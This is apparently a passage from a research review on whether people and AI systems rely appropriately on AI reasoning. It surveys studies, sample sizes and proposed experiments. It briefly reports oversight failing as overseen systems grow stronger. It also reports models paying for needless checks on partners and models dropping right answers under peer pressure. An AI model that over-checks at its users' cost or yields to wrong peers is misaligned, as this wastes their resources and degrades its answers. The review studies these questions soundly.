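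Novice participants suit some studies, since many people who consult a chatbot are novices too. But results from lay people are a poor guide to how physicians would do, because a physician may see at once that a dose is too high. When a study uses a simulated AI, the researchers decide where it fails, so its errors may lack the patterns that users of a real system could learn.

The count leaves out preprints. It is also limited to experiments with known right answers, because the usual measures of appropriate reliance require them, so it can't show how rarely researchers study other questions. Raees and Papangelis separately claim that researchers have done very little to develop measures for generative AI, whose output often has no fixed right answer.

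Newer studies do include experts, but only in small numbers, whereas the 22 studies averaged 309 participants. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), 11 of 15 researchers found that they had to keep re-establishing their trust in AI tools by checking the output. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) included 16 clinicians. The nine senior ones checked the AI's output more actively than the seven junior ones, which is another reason not to assume that experts behave like novices.

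In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), Yan, Fang and colleagues had three physicians compare the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 on 315 cases, with and without access to tools such as literature search. The physicians preferred the reasoning with tools in 84% of cases. That figure could easily reflect the personal tastes of just three people, even though the number of cases makes it look precise.

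Few studies follow people for long. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that researchers usually measure reliance and trust immediately after people see the AI's output. It names a few exceptions, including a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI over time, although they knew it was imperfect.

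Studies of people who supervise agents are also short and small. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) reports on 20 computer science students who each spent about 45 minutes with OpenClaw, an agent that can send emails, write files and run commands. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 participants in each of their browser studies.

The coverage of the main questions is therefore very uneven:

| Question | Evidence | Who or what researchers tested | Strongest study |
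|---|---|---|---|
| Does seeing the reasoning help people judge a single answer? | Many experiments, mixed results | Mostly lay people | Vasconcelos and colleagues, who varied how hard it was to check the explanation |
| Does the displayed reasoning reflect what produced the answer? | Many tests, few shared methods | AI models, very few people | Mayne and colleagues, who compared 18 models |
| Is stated confidence accurate? | Many tests on question sets | AI models | Michael and colleagues, who varied only the difficulty |
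| Do people adjust to confidence and past performance? | Some experiments | Students and online workers | Jones and colleagues, who randomly assigned feedback |
| Can a weaker checker judge a stronger AI? | Some experiments | Lay people, freelancers and AI judges | Barres and colleagues, who gave AI judges written checks and then hid them |
| How does experts' reliance change over months? | Little | Small groups of professionals | Kahr and colleagues' field study |
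| Can people supervise an agent's long tasks? | Little | Office workers and students | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues |
| Do people rely sensibly on moral and personal advice? | Little | Mostly lay people | Park, Deng and colleagues, who planted flaws in moral reasoning |

Researchers know most about lay people who make single decisions with known answers, and about the accuracy of AI confidence on sets of questions. Work on confidence is now detailed enough to compare methods directly. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that agreement among repeated answers had about twice the resolution of stated confidence, meaning it separated right answers from wrong ones much better, but it needed about ten times as much computation. Stated confidence also changed with how the researchers asked for it.

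Evidence on checkers weaker than the systems they oversee is growing, but much of it comes from artificial settings. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study of four games, including debate and the party game Mafia, in which every method of oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. Unlike games, a company's strategy or a family's decision usually has no clear winner.

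### Conclusions that nobody can check

Ibrahim and colleagues say that overreliance is harder to detect in life choices, creative decisions and ethical judgements, because these have no clear standard of correctness. The problem is serious because people seem to reduce their reliance on a failing AI only when feedback reveals its errors, so they could follow poor advice for years if nobody can check it.

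Existing studies of such advice measure other things. Park and colleagues offered people a choice of three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas and also asked which adviser they would use in new tasks. Participants chose no adviser 12% of the time when the task was a consultation, and 38% when the AI would act for them. These choices were hypothetical, so they don't show whether anyone would follow the advice. The researchers found only 18 dilemmas, out of an initial 200, that clearly set two values against each other, so the eight they used were more clear-cut than most real ones.

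In *Tailored to you* (2026), people used a chatbot over several sessions, and their uptake of its advice rose slightly. But uptake doesn't show whether the advice was good.

Researchers could fill this gap with questions that nobody can settle yet but that someone will settle soon. Mathematicians could read AI-written arguments for new mathematical statements that have no formal proof yet, and estimate how likely each argument is to be right. A comparison group would see only the statements. Once Lean had accepted a proof of each statement or its negation, researchers could calculate Brier scores for both groups. They would need to include arguments for false statements and leave out statements that remained unsettled.

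Ethical advice can't be checked against a later answer in this way, but researchers can test whether people judge it consistently. They could write arguments for both sides of a dilemma, plant a flaw in half of them and randomly assign one to each participant. Suppose the flaw lowers acceptance from 70% to 66% when people already favour the conclusion, and from 40% to 20% when they don't. That would suggest that people examine an argument much less closely when they like its conclusion. Park, Deng and colleagues found a correlation of this kind, but they did not randomly assign the conclusion.

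Some questions are uncheckable only because no single expert knows enough. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) offers a way to measure an AI's accuracy on these, using experts who can say what an answer is not. A heart specialist, for example, may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient has. Suppose there are five possible diagnoses, and for each patient an expert rules out one of the four wrong ones at random. The expert never contradicts a right answer and contradicts a wrong one a quarter of the time. If experts contradict the AI on 5% of patients, its error rate is about:

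4 × 5% = 20%

The method can't help with a dilemma on which experts disagree about what would make an answer wrong.

A person might also check an AI by questioning it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives mathematical guarantees for such conversations, but these depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Researchers would have to measure both rates in an experiment with ordinary users before they could use the theory to work out how many questions a user should ask.

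### Reliance over months as models change

Raees and Papangelis and *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* both say that researchers have neglected how reliance develops over time. Besides the field study in logistics, several studies partly contradict this. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people's agreement with the AI rose from a little over 20% to 28.5% during a month of conversations, while their independent thinking did not measurably change. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed users in three waves and found that they came to see AI as more reliable.

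Neither result shows whether people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Agreeing with the AI more often might be sensible if it was usually right. Early results can also reverse. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a 2018 study by Stevenson found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk-assessment tool's recommendations, then drifted back toward their earlier practice.

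These studies also don't appear to separate the effect of experience from the effect of a new model. An experiment could do this with two downloadable models, which researchers can keep unchanged during the study. The older model would make most of its mistakes in calculations and the newer one in reading documents. Professionals would use the older model for three months. Researchers would then leave a third of them on it, switch a third to the newer model without telling them, and switch a third with a note on how the newer model's weaknesses differ.

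The researchers would slip in tasks with known answers, perhaps one in every 20, and calculate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance every two weeks. If people who received no note kept checking mainly the calculations, their old experience would be misleading them. A final week without AI would test whether participants could still do the work themselves. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* argues that even the existing long studies neglect this question.

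### Organisations that act on AI reasoning

Most experiments test one person with one AI. In a hospital or a bank, an AI's conclusion may pass through several people before anyone acts on it, and each may assume that someone else has checked it.

Suppose three reviewers each catch 40% of errors and work independently. Together they catch 78%:

1 − 0.6³ = 78%

If each relaxes because the others will also look, and so catches only 15%, together they catch 39%:

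1 − 0.85³ = 39%

The company would then do slightly worse with three reviewers than with one careful one. Experiments on individuals can't show which of these happens.

No review seems to have counted studies of organisations, so the size of this gap is uncertain. Relevant cases include the Kentucky courts and the company that ordered its 802 developers to double their output with AI. Ibrahim and colleagues examined 1,339 reports from a database of AI incidents, and counted a report as a case of overreliance only if three language models all classed it as one. Such cases have become more common, but the database can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody reports the times people relied on an AI and nothing went wrong.

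The closest experiment concerns an organisation's clients. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a university timetable with a simulated human adviser. In some versions the adviser overlooked an invalid course and an AI helped correct the mistake, so everyone ended up with a valid timetable. People had less trust in an adviser who had made a mistake, but they did not trust the AI more for correcting it.

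*Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) covers medicine and academic advising, with 323 participants. Whether the expert succeeded or failed made no significant difference to three ratings of the expert and the AI as a team. Both experiments measured attitudes towards an organisation's advice but did not test how the organisation reached it.

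*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats oversight as a matter of organisational design first and interface design second. A company could test this by sending AI-written reports with planted errors to randomly chosen teams. Some teams would have one reviewer, some would have three who knew about one another, and some would have three who each checked a separate part. The main result would be the share of errors that reached the final decision. A monitor outside the teams would have to remove the errors before anyone acted on them.

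### AI systems that rely on other AIs

Research on whether AI systems rely appropriately on one another is recent but growing quickly. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, asked 23 downloadable models questions and then told them that other models had given a different answer. The table shows how often a model gave up a right answer for the other models' wrong one:

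| What the other models did | General knowledge | Hard science | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gave a wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Most gave a wrong answer and one gave the right one | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| All four gave the same wrong answer | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| All four also said they were certain | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| All four also gave a one-line reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

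The other models were less persuasive when they claimed to be certain, whereas people tend to rely more on answers that sound certain. Some of the right answers were lucky guesses, which there is little reason for a model to keep. But even among right answers that a model had kept when one other model disagreed and was wrong, it gave up 14.7% of those on general knowledge and 34.4% of those on hard science when all four other models disagreed with it.

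Hussain and Nielbo measured "resistance", or how often a model keeps its right answer when the others are wrong, and "receptivity", or how often it adopts the others' right answer when its own is wrong. These closely match relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance in people. Attempts to make models more independent also made them less receptive, as some attempts with people did. Asking a model to reflect raised its resistance on general knowledge by 7.9 percentage points but lowered its receptivity by 15.3. Only step-by-step reasoning improved both, and only in subjects where the models could work out the answers for themselves.

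Labels also influence models. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 models the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when the peers had no group label, 16.7% when the label matched the model's own group and 7.6% when it did not. Even meaningless labels such as "Group Blue" and "Group Green" had an effect. When a model's own group was wrong, one group member with the right answer made almost no difference. When the peer with the right answer came from the other group, models followed the wrong majority more often, 21.4% of the time. Asking the models to reason first removed most of these effects.

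*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested what models do with evidence about a partner's reliability. In each of 324 scenarios, a model made three decisions, such as whether to delegate a task, check the result or take over. Chu and Huang specified every probability and cost, so they could calculate the best choice exactly. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice in all three decisions in 96.9% of scenarios, and Qwen3.8 27B, the weakest of the seven models, did so in 56.5%.

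Many of the mistakes came from too much checking. In one scenario, testing a partner cost 0.30 but reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, and six of the seven models paid for the test. In 32 scenarios where it was best not to test, Claude Sonnet 5 tested 29 times. An agent that checks everything can spend more on tests than it saves by avoiding losses, though a user might welcome the caution.

The scenarios gave the models the rules that governed their partners' performance, which models wouldn't have for real partners. In the other two experiments, the peers gave at most a one-line reason. These limits suggest that less is known about what happens when one AI acts on another's long argument and a person then acts on the result.

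To study this, researchers could have one model solve problems and plant an error in half its solutions. A second model would decide whether to use each solution after seeing the answer alone, a summary, or the full trace. In half the cases, the second model would be a copy of the first, to test whether models overlook their own kind of mistake. A person would then accept or reject the final result. The researchers would measure the second model's resistance and receptivity, and count how many planted errors the person accepted.

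### Users outside rich Western countries

The gap with the best evidence concerns where participants come from. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) found 206 studies, published between January 2012 and July 2022, that asked people about AI explanations. Of these, 99 did not report their participants' country or region. Of the other 107, 87 had participants only from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) countries, nine had none from WEIRD countries and 11 had participants from both groups of countries. The share of all 206 studies with participants only from WEIRD countries is therefore between 42% and 90%, depending on who took part in the 99.

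Peters and Carman found conclusions about people in general in 75 of the 107 studies, and 63 of these had only Western participants.

Culture could affect how people respond to AI explanations, because people in different places explain behaviour differently. In psychological studies, Americans have tended to explain a person's actions by their character or beliefs. People in countries such as India, Korea and Saudi Arabia have more often pointed to social roles or circumstances. Most AI explanations resemble the first kind, as when a program says that it "thinks" an exercise suits a student's level. It could instead say that the exercise suited most other students at that level. None of the 206 studies compared how people responded to the two kinds, so we can't tell from them whether the difference affects reliance on AI.

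The count ends in 2022, and newer studies may have narrowed the gap. Rathi and colleagues, for example, ran tests in French, German and Japanese, and their results differed considerably between languages. AI use outside the West is large enough to justify more studies there. The World Economic Forum's *The trust gap* (2025) reports that 80% of Singapore's residents use AI, and that a quarter of people in Hong Kong and Indonesia have tried using AI for their mental health.

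A suitable experiment would run the same task in several countries, with both kinds of explanation and a group that sees only answers. It should measure how many right and wrong answers people accept, because an explanation that people like may not help them. It should also record how well people in each country do without AI, because differences in schooling could otherwise be mistaken for differences in culture. Peters and Carman recommend recruiting through websites with more international participants, but these websites would miss people without computers.

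### Explanation, confidence and checking in one experiment

Existing experiments have studied some of the main aids to judgement together. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues varied explanations and sources, and Zhang and colleagues studied confidence and explanations. Warren and colleagues gave all participants the AI's confidence and the evidence, and varied only the explanation. A single search of preprints found no experiment that varied explanation, confidence and access to evidence together, though it may have missed one.

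It matters which aids are combined, because one may weaken another. When Villavicencio and colleagues showed people a confidence score for each step, people clicked on sources less often and became less confident in their own final answers. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares three ways to help people check an AI's answer against a document: an AI explanation, passages retrieved from the document, or the whole document. Explanations and passages both saved time, but explanations made people worse at spotting wrong answers. For complicated questions, the whole document may have been best.

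An experiment with eight groups would cover every combination of the three aids. If each person judged four wrong answers, about 400 people would be enough to detect a difference of 7 percentage points between those who saw explanations and those who didn't. Testing whether explanations help 7 points more when people also see the AI's confidence means comparing two differences. That doubles the margin of error, so the experiment would need four times as many people, or about 1,600.

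The confidence figures would have to be accurate, or the experiment would mostly measure the harm done by inaccurate ones. Researchers could derive the figures from repeated answers to the same question and check them beforehand on similar questions.

### Why the gaps persist

Experiments need known answers, so researchers choose questions that have them. Yan and colleagues began with 4,460 medical cases, mostly from examinations and textbooks, and kept 315. Each case had to have a single definitive answer. That rule would have excluded a patient with several illnesses and no clear diagnosis, though a physician may need advice more in such a case.

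Lay participants are also cheap and easy to find. Park and colleagues paid $12.55 an hour for sessions that typically lasted 21 minutes, which comes to about $4.40 per person and roughly $530 for all 121 participants. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) used 56 unpaid volunteers, mostly young and familiar with AI, who each answered seven questions about videos. Recruiting 56 surgeons for six months would cost far more and require their hospitals' agreement.

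Cost doesn't explain every gap. The combined experiment would cost about $7,000, at $4.40 for each of its 1,600 participants, yet nobody seems to have run it. A likelier reason is that the research communities are largely separate and each tests the aid it proposes.

Models also change faster than researchers can publish. Yan and colleagues collected o3's answers in June 2025, and their paper appeared a year later, when o3 was no longer a leading model. A study that followed experts for a year would be even further behind when it came out. This is a serious problem for studies that measure how good one model's explanations are, but less of one for studies of people's habits, such as whether they keep checking after a long run of right answers. Researchers can reduce the problem by publishing their tasks and planted errors, so that others can repeat the experiment with a newer model.
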